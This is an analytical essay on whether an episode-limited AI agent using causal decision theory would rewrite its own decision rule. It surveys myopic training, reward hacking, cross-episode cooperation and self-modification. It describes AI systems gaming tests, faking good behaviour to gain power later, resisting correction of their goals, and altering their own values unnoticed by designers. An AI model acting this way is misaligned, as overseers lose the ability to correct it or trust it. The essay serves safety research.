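# Would an Episode-Limited Causal Reasoner Keep Its Own Decision Rule?

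## Episode-limited agents and the demand that they stay as they are

An episode-limited agent is an AI system whose goal covers only what happens within its current episode, a bounded stretch of work such as one game of chess or one programming task. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that it repeats whatever earned reward. Some AI safety researchers hope to build powerful systems with this limit, because an agent with no stake in later episodes has no reason to behave well now in order to gain power later.

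Whether the limit holds also depends on how the agent reasons. Under some decision theories, which are accounts of what makes a choice rational, an agent that cares only about the present can still have reasons to do favours for its past and future selves. Causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its act would cause, seems to rule those favours out. But according to an old argument, a causal reasoner able to rewrite itself would choose a different rule. If that is right, an agent built as an episode-limited causal reasoner may not stay one for long.

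### Why designers want short horizons

The current form of the proposal comes from Google DeepMind. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses "multi-step reward hacking", in which a system earns high reward through a strategy that needs at least two steps and that its designers would reject if they understood it. In one experiment, a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that must pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass.

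Ordinary training produces this because it credits each step with everything that follows. At step i the system learns to maximise

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. Setting γ to zero leaves only r(i), and the system gains nothing from arranging an easy test for itself. It also loses any trained-in foresight, so Farquhar and colleagues add an approval term: an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, made without waiting to see how things turn out. In the programming experiment the resulting model looked worse by the reward it was collecting and did much better on high-quality tests that the experimenters had held back. It still had an incentive to impress the overseer at each step. It had none to prepare the ground for later rewards.

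AI systems may also develop short horizons without anyone designing them to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes models that come to care about little except the reward for their current actions, and argues that recent misbehaviour in AI systems has been moving in this direction. So the question of what such an agent would do with a chance to change itself matters beyond one safety proposal.

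### What counts as an episode

"Episode" has two meanings, and people conflate them. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is whatever natural-looking unit developers give reward at the end of, such as a game for a chess program or a conversation for a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the span over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be far shorter than six months, but it cannot be longer, because no update to the model responded to anything after 1 July.

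Calling a period an episode does not ensure that training discourages the agent from pursuing rewards beyond it. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day either takes +1 reward for itself or gives +10 to the next day's agent. Even if the developers treat each day as an episode, their algorithm may push the agent either to take the 1 or to pass on the 10.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already run a test of this kind. Their agent played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The experimenters set the discount factor γ to zero, so the agent ought to have ignored the next round and defected. Agents trained with a plain policy-gradient method, which strengthens actions according to the reward they earned, did learn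 to defect. When the experimenters added population-based training, an outer loop that periodically replaces the worst learners in a group with copies of the best, the agents often cooperated with their future selves, even though the reward was the same.

Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, went wrong without any outer loop. In three of five runs it settled into cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent that mostly repeats itself tends to cooperate in rounds that follow cooperation, and those are the rounds with high rewards, so rewards caused by the previous move raise its estimate of what cooperating is worth. This is a mechanical version of a pattern discussed below, which is a mistake or an insight depending on one's decision theory.

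Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one. An episode need not match a transcript. If developers give a model separate reward for checking its finished work, the checking is a new episode, and if one reward covers the work in a dozen transcripts, all twelve belong to the same episode. If the definition includes the designers' purpose, an episode is the stretch of actions that share a reward in training, beyond which the designers do not want the agent to optimise. The length of an episode matters because, as Redwood Research points out, an agent that treats its whole deployment as a single episode might have time to seize power within it, and the limit would then offer little protection.

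### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

Myopic training rewards each action or episode only for its near-term consequences. Myopic cognition is reasoning inside the model that ignores later consequences. Nobody has shown that myopic training reliably produces myopic cognition.

Carlsmith describes a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It might learn to pursue coins only within those ten minutes, or it might learn to pursue coins for all time, which could earn just as much reward in every training run. The training updates don't depend on what happens after the tenth minute, so they neither push the model towards the longer goal nor reliably push it away. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this limit applies to their own method, which removes an incentive but does not guarantee what the finished model will pursue.

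*How LLMs Are and Are Not Myopic* (2023) distinguishes failing to think about the future from failing to value it. A model that predicts the next move in a chess game has to work out how the opponent will reply several moves on, even if it values only predicting that one move. An episode-limited agent is short-sighted in what it values, but it may know that other episodes came before and will come after, that nearly identical agents act in them, and roughly how those agents reason. This knowledge makes decision theory relevant.

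### Three problems and three rules

Under all the rules at issue, an agent should maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The rules differ in what the agent should hold fixed when it imagines taking another action.

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed everything that the act does not cause. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, states the rule as choosing actions that causally promote good outcomes, even when those actions are a sign of bad outcomes that they do not cause. In symbols, the value of an act A is

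U(A) = Σ P(K)·u(A, K)

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. The probability P(K) stays the same whichever act the agent is considering.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*. An FDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts it. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world working on the same sum. Neither causes the other's answer, yet it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different correct answer while the other's answer stays the same.

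Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, in which the agent also chooses the output of its algorithm everywhere the algorithm runs. The theory is called updateless because the agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe this in *Embedded Agency* as doing whatever your earlier self would have committed to.

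In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and left it empty otherwise. A CDT agent reasons that its choice cannot change the contents. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so the agent takes both, whatever p is. An FDT agent treats the prediction as varying with its decision. Taking the opaque box alone is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes only the opaque box.

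Defenders of CDT know that their agents end up with less money than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) sets out the causal position for a version in which both boxes are transparent. Almost everyone who takes one box ends up with a million, and almost everyone who takes both ends up with $1,000. On this view, taking both is still rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than the alternative, and the predictor rewards people for a disposition to choose badly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, and that any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

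In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy, and death would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. It knows this in advance, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it behind. UDT judges the policy from the desert. If the driver disbelieves 1 percent of honest promises and believes 1 percent of lies, the expected cost is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 for a policy of paying and $990,000 for a policy of not paying. The UDT agent therefore pays, even though it has already had the lift, and so does an FDT agent.

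In the copy dilemma, an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself in a separate room. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A CDT agent treats the copy's move as unknown but fixed. Defecting scores one point more against either move, so both defect and each gets 1. An FDT or UDT agent treats the two moves as a single decision, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each or 1 each, and it cooperates.

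All three cases are Newcomb-like problems, in which something other than the act's effects, such as a prediction or a copy's choice, depends on how the agent decides. CDT does worse in each by its own measure of value, but it has firmer foundations. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a general method for working out which things depend on a decision procedure in their sense, whereas causal dependence has a developed theory. Demski and Garrabrant add that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, which no realistic agent can.

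CDT appeals to people who want a short-sighted agent because it fails to cooperate. *Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) observes that CDT recognises fewer ways for an agent to exert influence than its rivals do. *Defining Myopia* (Demski, 2019) warns against combining short-sightedness with any rule that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the agent at each decision point would bargain with itself at the others and drift back towards acting as a single far-sighted agent.

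### The button game

In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger (2021) use a toy case to show how such a bargain could arise. An agent that wants reward only in the current episode can press a button or refrain. Pressing gives +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next.

It looks as though the agent must press. The −10 falls on somebody else, in effect. But the agent has a predecessor who faced the same button, so its reward in the current episode depends on two choices:

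| | Agent presses | Agent refrains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predecessor pressed | −9 | −10 |
| Predecessor refrained | +1 | 0 |

A CDT agent compares the payoffs within each row, because its predecessor's choice is already made. Pressing earns one point more in either row, so the agent presses. This is the copy dilemma again, with the copy in the previous episode.

Now suppose the agent treats its predecessor's choice as tied to its own, because both reason in the same way and both know it. This rules out the mixed cells, in which one presses and the other refrains. The agent then gets −9 if it presses and 0 if it refrains, so it gains 9 by refraining. It gives up a point and spares its successor a loss of 10, though it never cared about its successor. Xu and Hubinger call this superrationality, which means treating the choices of similar reasoners as linked. They also describe a version framed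 as a deal, in which the agent refrains if and only if the agent before it refrained.

The correlation between the agent's choice and its predecessor's need not be perfect. Refraining gives up 1 point and may save 10, so it has the higher expected payoff if the predecessor is more than ten percentage points likelier to have pressed when the agent presses than when it refrains. Two runs of the same trained model could easily be correlated that strongly. The argument is weakest in the first episode, where there is no predecessor and refraining only loses a point, but an agent in a long series would usually have little reason to think it came first.

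Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press the button, even though an agent that always presses does far worse over a long run of episodes. Refraining stands in for deceptive alignment, in which a model with unwanted goals behaves well during training so that it can pursue them later. Both involve giving up something now for more later. If an agent refrains in the toy case, its short time horizon has failed to prevent this trade, which was its only purpose. The analogy is loose in places. Xu and Hubinger admit that it is unclear what would correspond to reward in the real case, and suggest survival (avoiding a large update that would overwrite the model) or the chance of deployment. Pressing is also a good sign only in an agent that wants reward, since a perfectly short-sighted agent could have "do not press the button" as its goal.

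### Five requirements for a limited decision rule

Much of the trouble, on their account, comes from the agent being too clever about its situation. They therefore sketch what they call, half in jest, a "dumb decision theory", and ask five things of an agent that follows it:

1. It always defects against copies of itself in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and always takes both boxes in problems like Newcomb's.
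2. It always tries to cheat on acausal trades, which are exchanges of favours between agents who cannot affect each other and rely on predicting each other instead. It may pose as an agent that keeps such bargains, but it cannot bind itself in advance.
3. It never reasons about anthropic uncertainty, that is, uncertainty about which agent it is or where in time it stands. It always thinks it knows.
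4. It never accepts a counterfactual mugging.
5. It never modifies itself into an agent of another kind, and never creates one.

Wei Dai's version of counterfactual mugging helps explain the fourth item. A coin has landed heads, and a predictor asks the agent for $100. Had the coin landed tails, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 if it had expected the agent to pay on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money. But if the predictor is reliable, a policy of paying, chosen before the toss, gains $4,950 on average, so a UDT agent pays and a CDT agent refuses. Xu and Hubinger give the case an episodic form with two buttons. STOP ends everything and gives the current agent +1. DEFERENCE gives the current agent -1 and the previous episode's agent +10. An agent may press DEFERENCE if it suspects that its past self is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist.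 A deployed model that reasoned this way might keep serving the aims of its earlier versions.

Xu and Hubinger find that CDT meets the first, second and fourth requirements and may meet the third. They conclude that it fails the fifth because "CDT agents will self-modify to accept acausal trade deals and counterfactual muggings." A causal reasoner that could choose its own successor would therefore remove the limits that made it attractive.

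They support this in one clause, stating that CDT achieves lower utility than UDT or FDT on many decision problems. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more carefully that, under CDT, an agent should stop using CDT for future dilemmas but keep using it for any already under way. In both versions, the agent's reason to change is the payoffs of problems it has yet to face. Xu and Hubinger treat the limit on the decision rule and the limit on the time horizon as separate properties, and they do not work out whether an agent with both would still have that reason.

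## Why a causal reasoner would rewrite itself, and into what

Xu and Hubinger's claim that a CDT agent would rewrite itself needs one premise beyond CDT, which is that changing one's decision rule is an act like any other, done at some time t and with effects. The agent can therefore weigh the change as it would weigh buying insurance, by comparing what changing would cause with what staying the same would cause. It can do this without doubting CDT or caring about anything new. We assume for now that the agent has no time limit and values a dollar next year as much as a dollar today.

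### What the rewrite is worth

Suppose this agent expects to face Newcomb's problem after t. It can install a disposition to take only the opaque box, or it can stay a CDT agent and take both. With probability s, the predictor scans the agent after t, in which case she correctly reads the disposition it has by then with probability r. With probability 1 − s, she relies on information from before t, so nothing the agent does at t can affect her prediction, and the opaque box is full with some probability q.

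| What the agent cannot influence at t | Probability | Payoff if it installs one-boxing | Payoff if it stays a CDT agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan after t, correct reading | s·r | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Scan after t, wrong reading | s·(1 − r) | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Older information, box full | (1 − s)·q | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Older information, box empty | (1 − s)·(1 − q) | $0 | $1,000 |

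The rows are the hypotheses K from the formula for U(A), so one set of probabilities serves for both acts. When one multiplies out and subtracts, q cancels, and installing one-boxing gains

s(2r − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

The agent gives up $1,000 for certain, because a one-boxer always leaves the transparent box behind, but it raises its chance of getting $1,000,000 by s(2r − 1). With an accuracy of r = 0.9, the exchange is worthwhile once s exceeds 0.00125, or one chance in 800. That accuracy is plausible for software. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of an agent whose programmers know its workings well enough to predict, nine times in ten, whether it will cooperate with them.

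The threshold is this low mainly because the stakes are so lopsided. If the opaque box held at most $10,000, s would have to exceed 0.125, and at $1,250 or less the rewrite would never pay against a predictor of that accuracy. But these thresholds belong to a crude rewrite, which makes the agent take one box everywhere. A better one makes it take one box if the predictor scanned it after t, and both boxes if her information is older. Provided the agent will be able to tell which case it is in, this conditional rule gains

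s × [(2r − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000],

which at r = 0.9 comes to $799,000 × s. That is positive for any s above zero, so the agent should make the change unless the change itself costs more than that.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, s equals 1 because the driver has not yet questioned the agent. If the agent rewrites itself in the desert, it will almost certainly get the lift. Once it reaches the city it has already had the lift, so rewriting itself then would gain it nothing and cost it $1,000.

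A causal reasoner would adopt a new disposition only if doing so would bring about a better result, not simply to resemble people who do well. Yudkowsky and Soares, drawing on work by Burgess from 2004, compare Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A CDT agent would gladly bind itself to take one box if the commitment took effect before the prediction, but it would not bind itself to avoid smoking, because abstaining would do nothing to the lesion.

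In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares (2014) makes the bolder claim that any sufficiently powerful causal reasoner "would self-modify to stop using causal decision theory in short order". His reason is that Newcomb-like problems are the norm. The algebra supports a weaker claim, that the agent has a reason to change if it expects somebody to examine or copy it after t and to act on what they find. The strength of that reason depends on how likely this is, how much is at stake and how much the agent would lose by changing.

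### Before and after the copy

Soares and Fallenstein apply the same argument to the copy dilemma, and their version shows how much the outcome depends on timing. At time 1 the agent may rewrite itself. At time 2 somebody copies it. At time 3 the agent and its copy may each rewrite themselves, and at time 4 they play. As before, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

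If the agent leaves itself unchanged at time 1, the copying will produce two CDT agents, both will defect, and the agent will get 1. If it installs a disposition to cooperate, the copy will have that disposition too, and the agent will get 2. The rewrite causes the copy to cooperate, so CDT favours the rewrite. The copying need not be perfect. If the copy makes the same move as the agent with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m), or 3 − 2m. The rewrite is better whenever m is above 0.75.

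Now suppose the agent missed its chance to rewrite itself at time 1. At time 3 the copy exists, and nothing the agent does can change the copy's move, so staying a CDT agent earns one more point than rewriting, as in the original dilemma. The agent therefore declines to rewrite itself, the copy declines for the same reason, and each gets 1 point.

The agent wants the same things at both times, but its choice at time 1 can affect more than its choice at time 3. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as a drift in the agent's "optimization target", meaning its preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. At time 1 the agent ranks its later moves by everything they would have caused from then on, but at time 3 it counts only what they would cause from time 3 on, and the two rankings conflict. An agent that foresees this conflict at time 1 will give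 something up to prevent it.

The agent chooses cooperation because it scores highest among the dispositions it can pass on to both the original and the copy, not because it has come to value fair play. At time 1, it would expect to do even better by installing the instruction "defect if you are the original, cooperate if you are the copy", which would earn the original 3 points. But with an exact copy, neither party can tell which one it is, so neither can follow that instruction.

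### Son-of-CDT

Soares and Fallenstein say that a causal reasoner able to install any decision rule at time t should turn itself into an agent that from then on does whatever would have been best according to causal reasoning carried out at t. AI researchers call this rule Son-of-CDT. An agent that follows it keeps commitments, but only where others respond to the agent as it is after the change.

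Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, spells this out for Newcomb's problem. The new agent takes one box if the predictor examines it, but both if she examined its CDT parent and worked out what successor the parent would write. In the second case, her prediction already exists at time t. Although she foresaw the rewrite and filled the box accordingly, the rewrite cannot cause her prediction to have been different. Taking only one box would then forgo $1,000 for no gain, so the parent makes this case an exception to one-boxing.

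| | Prediction or copy made before t | Prediction or copy made after t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDT, never rewritten | Takes both boxes, defects | Takes both boxes, defects |
| Son-of-CDT | Takes both boxes, defects | Takes one box, cooperates |
| FDT and UDT | Take one box, cooperate | Take one box, cooperate |

The left-hand column shows why a CDT agent does not install FDT. An FDT agent takes one box however old the prediction is. By the CDT agent's reasoning, this forfeits $1,000 whenever the predictor's information dates from before t.

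Another difference comes from the two ideas to which Soares and Fallenstein trace UDT: choosing a policy in advance and choosing for every place where one's algorithm runs. At t, a causal reasoner has good reason to choose its later policy in advance, but no reason to choose for places it cannot causally affect. In counterfactual mugging, if at t the predictor has not yet examined the agent and the agent does not yet know how the coin landed, a policy of paying on heads is profitable, so the parent will install it. If the agent already knows at t that the coin landed heads, paying can only cost it $100, so the parent will install a policy of refusing, whereas a UDT agent pays in both cases.

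This means that anyone who learned about the system before the change can still exploit its successor. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a wealthy AI system and a researcher with a virus that, once released, will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. If the researcher has not yet obtained the system's source code, a CDT agent will pay to bind itself to refuse, because he will then see the refusal in the code and not release the virus.

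In the version Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the system's original code. He uses it to predict what the system will do, including whether it will rewrite itself, and the system still has time to do so before he decides. Being a system that refuses to pay would plainly be best, since he would foresee the refusal. But the system reasons that his prediction comes from the old code, which it can no longer change. If that prediction leads him to release the virus, paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so the system leaves itself able to pay. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a system certain that the researcher's simulation of it would also stay unpatched would spend $49 million to avoid receiving the patch.

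*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010), a philosophy paper, describes the same limit in terms of binding. It considers causal agents who can bind themselves, at any moment, to any future course of action. In one example, the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes her prediction before the agent is born. Binding can't influence a prediction made that early, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

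The cutoff persists across generations. According to Arbital, any further agents that Son-of-CDT creates will care about the same moment t, when the original CDT agent wrote its successor's code, because Son-of-CDT judges everything from the standpoint of t. A grandchild with a later cutoff would take both boxes against predictions made between t and that cutoff, which Son-of-CDT would count as a loss. Son-of-CDT is therefore reflectively stable, meaning that it does not recommend its own replacement, even though it still takes both boxes against predictions made before t.

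Beyond the cutoff, the rule's content depends on what the parent expects to encounter. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a decision rule that picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards exactly the agents that follow it. A CDT agent that expected to meet many such predictors after t would install the alphabetical rule. It would install a rule that one-boxes and cooperates only if it assumed that others respond to what it will do and not to how it decides.

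### When a causal reasoner has nothing to gain

In each of these cases, the agent gains by rewriting itself only because something outside it (a scan, a copying process, or a driver who can detect lies) responds directly to its decision rule. If s is zero in the formulas above, the crude rewrite loses $1,000 and the conditional one leaves the payoff unchanged.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a general result of this sort. At each step their agent chooses something to do in the world and also chooses the policy that it will follow from the next step on. It may pick any policy that it has a name for, at any time. It values each such choice as the average, over what it might observe next, of

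u₁ + γ × (value of continuing under the policy just installed)

where u₁ is the utility function the agent started with and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. They show that an agent that starts out with an optimal policy will only ever switch to policies whose actual choices are equally good by u₁. It might rewrite itself to compute faster, for instance. It will not rewrite itself to behave in a way that its original self would think worse.

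Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved earlier that an agent of this type will not modify itself if it makes changes only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, so their result covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. Their result is more useful for safety because it rules out bad rewrites, while the earlier proof showed only that an agent need not make them.

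The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent foresees how each rewrite would change its later behaviour and that it judges the future by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility function to return the maximum whatever happens. The program uses the bug if it evaluates the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. If it evaluates the future by its current function, it leaves the bug alone, because its later self would no longer try to win. A program that does not account for the effect of rewrites on its later behaviour is indifferent to them, and may damage itself by accident. The theorem also covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, so a policy it installs may be terrible in situations that never arise.

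The key assumption for Newcomb-like problems is that the agent's observations and utility depend on what it has done in the world and never on which policy it has installed. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption mainly technical, and say it is reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. A predictor who scans the agent violates it by making the contents of the box depend on the installed policy. Anyone who copies the agent and sets the copy against it violates it too. The theorem that rational agents leave themselves alone is therefore compatible with the derivation that causal reasoners rewrite themselves, because the theorem relies on this assumption and the derivation covers cases where it fails.

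Even in a world without predictors or copies, a causal reasoner can have a reason to bind itself if it faces infinitely many choices. Meacham discusses an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Accepting any given piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, because one piece never makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many. So if Eve follows CDT, she accepts every piece and ends up with −9. She would bind herself beforehand to stop after a hundred pieces if she could.

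The discounting in the theorem excludes such cases. What happens from step n on can change the agent's total utility by less than γⁿ⁻¹/(1 − γ), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Eve's penalty does not shrink, because all 10 units still depend on the remaining offers, however many she has already answered. Finite agents with finitely many choices do not face her problem either.

CDT is therefore reflectively stable when the agent's decision rule affects the outside world only through its acts, when its choices matter less the further off they are, and when it expects to keep its goal and go on reasoning well. Everitt and colleagues point out that this stability is awkward if the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function, because the agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

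### Self-recommendation as a test of a decision theory

Participants in the philosophical debate largely agree about what a causal reasoner would do if it could bind itself, but disagree about whether this counts against CDT as an account of rational choice.

The test goes back to Skyrms (1982), who observed that choosing a method for a series of decisions is itself a decision, so one can ask which method a given rule would recommend. In Meacham's more exact version, a rule is self-recommending, relative to a set of beliefs and desires, if following it produces a pattern of behaviour that the rule itself ranks best or tied for best.

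He adds that some failures of the test don't reflect badly on the agent's decision rule. A person who has seen a coin land heads, and knows she will forget it before she can bet, has reason to bind herself now to bet on heads. Someone who cares about the happiness of others, but expects to care only about money later, also has reason to bind himself. So does an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of his local bar and knows that he will drink if he goes. Meacham therefore applies the test only to agents who expect to update their beliefs properly, keep their desires and stick to their rule. CDT still fails the test in the case of Eve and the apple. Evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news of them would be, also fails it, in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes.

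Yudkowsky and Soares treat the failure as a defect. An FDT agent always acts as it would have committed itself to act, so it never needs to commit in advance. They say that, as far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems, by which they mean problems where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. They need this restriction because a mind reader who punished agents for using FDT would give FDT agents a reason to change too. But they concede that they cannot yet define fairness formally. Until someone does, a critic may suspect that the fair problems are just the ones in which FDT does well.

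Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne draw the opposite conclusion from Eve's misfortune. They argue that some situations exploit rational people who cannot bind themselves, and that the problem is this inability rather than their decision theory. Meacham gives the name "Binding Principle" to the idea that a bad result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. If we accept this principle, CDT and evidential decision theory both pass the test of self-recommendation.

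He rejects this excuse because a problem in which the agent can bind itself is a different problem. An omniscient agent would also escape the consequences of a theory's bad advice, and nobody thinks that excuses the theory. The excuse might work if every possible rule led to disaster without binding, but Meacham constructs one that doesn't. Under his "cohesive" decision theory, an agent should do whatever it would have bound itself to do at the start, given the beliefs and desires it had then. The causal version closely resembles Son-of-CDT with t moved back to the agent's first moment. It saves Eve but does not help against the predictor who made up her mind before the agent was born.

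Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes a different test, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He argues that CDT passes and evidential decision theory does not. He also dismisses the complaint that causal reasoners end up poorer, using a betting case that Meacham reports. The Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each of ten games. A winning bet on them pays $1 and a losing one costs $2, while a winning bet on their opponents pays $2 and a losing one costs $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose the bet. A causal reasoner ignores the prediction, bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to gain $7 in total. An evidential reasoner would rather win $2 than $1 if it is going to win, and rather lose $1 than $2 if it is going to lose, so it always bets against the Yankees and can expect to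 lose $7.

CDT can pass a test about regret even though a causal reasoner wants to become something else, because the reasoner wants the new disposition for its effects and still prefers the same acts. In the copy dilemma, before the copying, the agent wants a disposition to cooperate because the copy will inherit it. With the copy's move held fixed, the agent prefers to defect, both before and after the copying. Likewise, before the scan in Newcomb's problem, the agent wants to be a one-boxer because of the effect on the predictor, and it sees no value in leaving $1,000 on the table.

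Causal decision theorists can therefore accept both recommendations. Burgess's agent is right to make the commitment before the prediction, and an agent that failed to make it is right to take both boxes afterwards. Joyce, among others, holds that it is rational to defect against a perfect copy, and he can consistently add that it would have been rational, an hour earlier, to turn oneself into a cooperator. On this view, CDT's advice changes over time only because the agent can influence the prediction, or the copy's choice, beforehand but not afterwards.

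The philosopher Arif Ahmed develops the point about time with a harder case, which Schwarz examines in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. In Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor, who is almost always right, expected the agent to take it alone. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that the predictor was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

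| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet that she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When it has to bet, the agent trusts the predictor and bets that she was right. But in both columns, taking one box and betting that she was right pays less than taking two boxes and betting that she was wrong, and taking two boxes and betting that she was right pays less than taking one box and betting that she was wrong. So whichever boxes it takes, the agent follows a sequence of choices that it knows to be worse than another. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theorists have lost their best argument for taking both boxes, which was that one should never choose an option one knows to be worse than another.

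Schwarz replies that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like those of another person. When two people defect against each other, both would have done better if both had cooperated, but a causal decision theorist does not conclude that either made a mistake. Schwarz also gives a variant in which planning ahead leads to a worse result. The agent may toss a coin to decide about the boxes, and the predictor cannot foresee how it will land. A causal reasoner who settled the whole plan in advance would toss the coin and bet against the predictor, for an average of $75. One who made each choice as it came would, on the version of CDT that Schwarz favours, take one box, bet on the predictor and almost certainly collect $125. If he is right, the choices an agent would plan in advance do not automatically override those it would make when the time comes.

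In *On Functional Decision Theory* he draws a related distinction between which act is rational in a given situation and which decision rule an engineer should give an agent meant to score as much as possible over its lifetime. The engineer's answer depends on the agent's environment. If someone were set on giving FDT agents only bad options, it would be foolish to build one, but this would tell us little about which acts are rational.

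The engineer can also change what the agent cares about instead of its decision rule. In Schwarz's version of the copy dilemma, two clones each serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose each cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, and so wants to minimize the total. If the other stays silent, the total is 2 years if she stays silent too and 10 if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is 10 either way. A causal reasoner with these concerns therefore stays silent without needing another decision theory. Schwarz says that for a world like ours he would build an agent that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem practically never arises.

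A causal reasoner at time t has the same options as the engineer. It could prepare for a copy dilemma by making itself care about its copies, without changing its decision rule. Designers who checked only whether the system still reasoned causally would not notice the change.

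## What is left of the argument when only the current episode counts

The argument that a causal reasoner would rewrite itself counts every benefit of the rewrite, however late it comes. An episode-limited agent counts only what arrives before its episode ends, at a time T. Soares and Fallenstein place no such limit on their agent, so the following formula extends their argument and is not a result of theirs. For an agent that could rewrite itself at time t, doing so is worth

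V = E(R if it rewrites itself) − E(R if it does not) − c

where R is the reward it collects in the current episode from t to T, E means the expected value, and c is what the change costs in effort or lost time. As CDT requires, both expectations use the same probabilities for everything the agent cannot affect.

Suppose the agent keeps the same goal until T and already acts as well as that goal and its decision rule allow. Then a new rule can raise R only through somebody who responds to the agent as it is after the change. If the rewrite alters its behaviour only in such encounters,

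V = Σ sᵢ·gᵢ − c

where gᵢ is what the new disposition gains in encounter i, and sᵢ is the probability that the other party examines or copies the agent after t and that the benefit arrives by T. Encounters that rest on information from before t drop out, as they do for Son-of-CDT. So do encounters that pay off after T.

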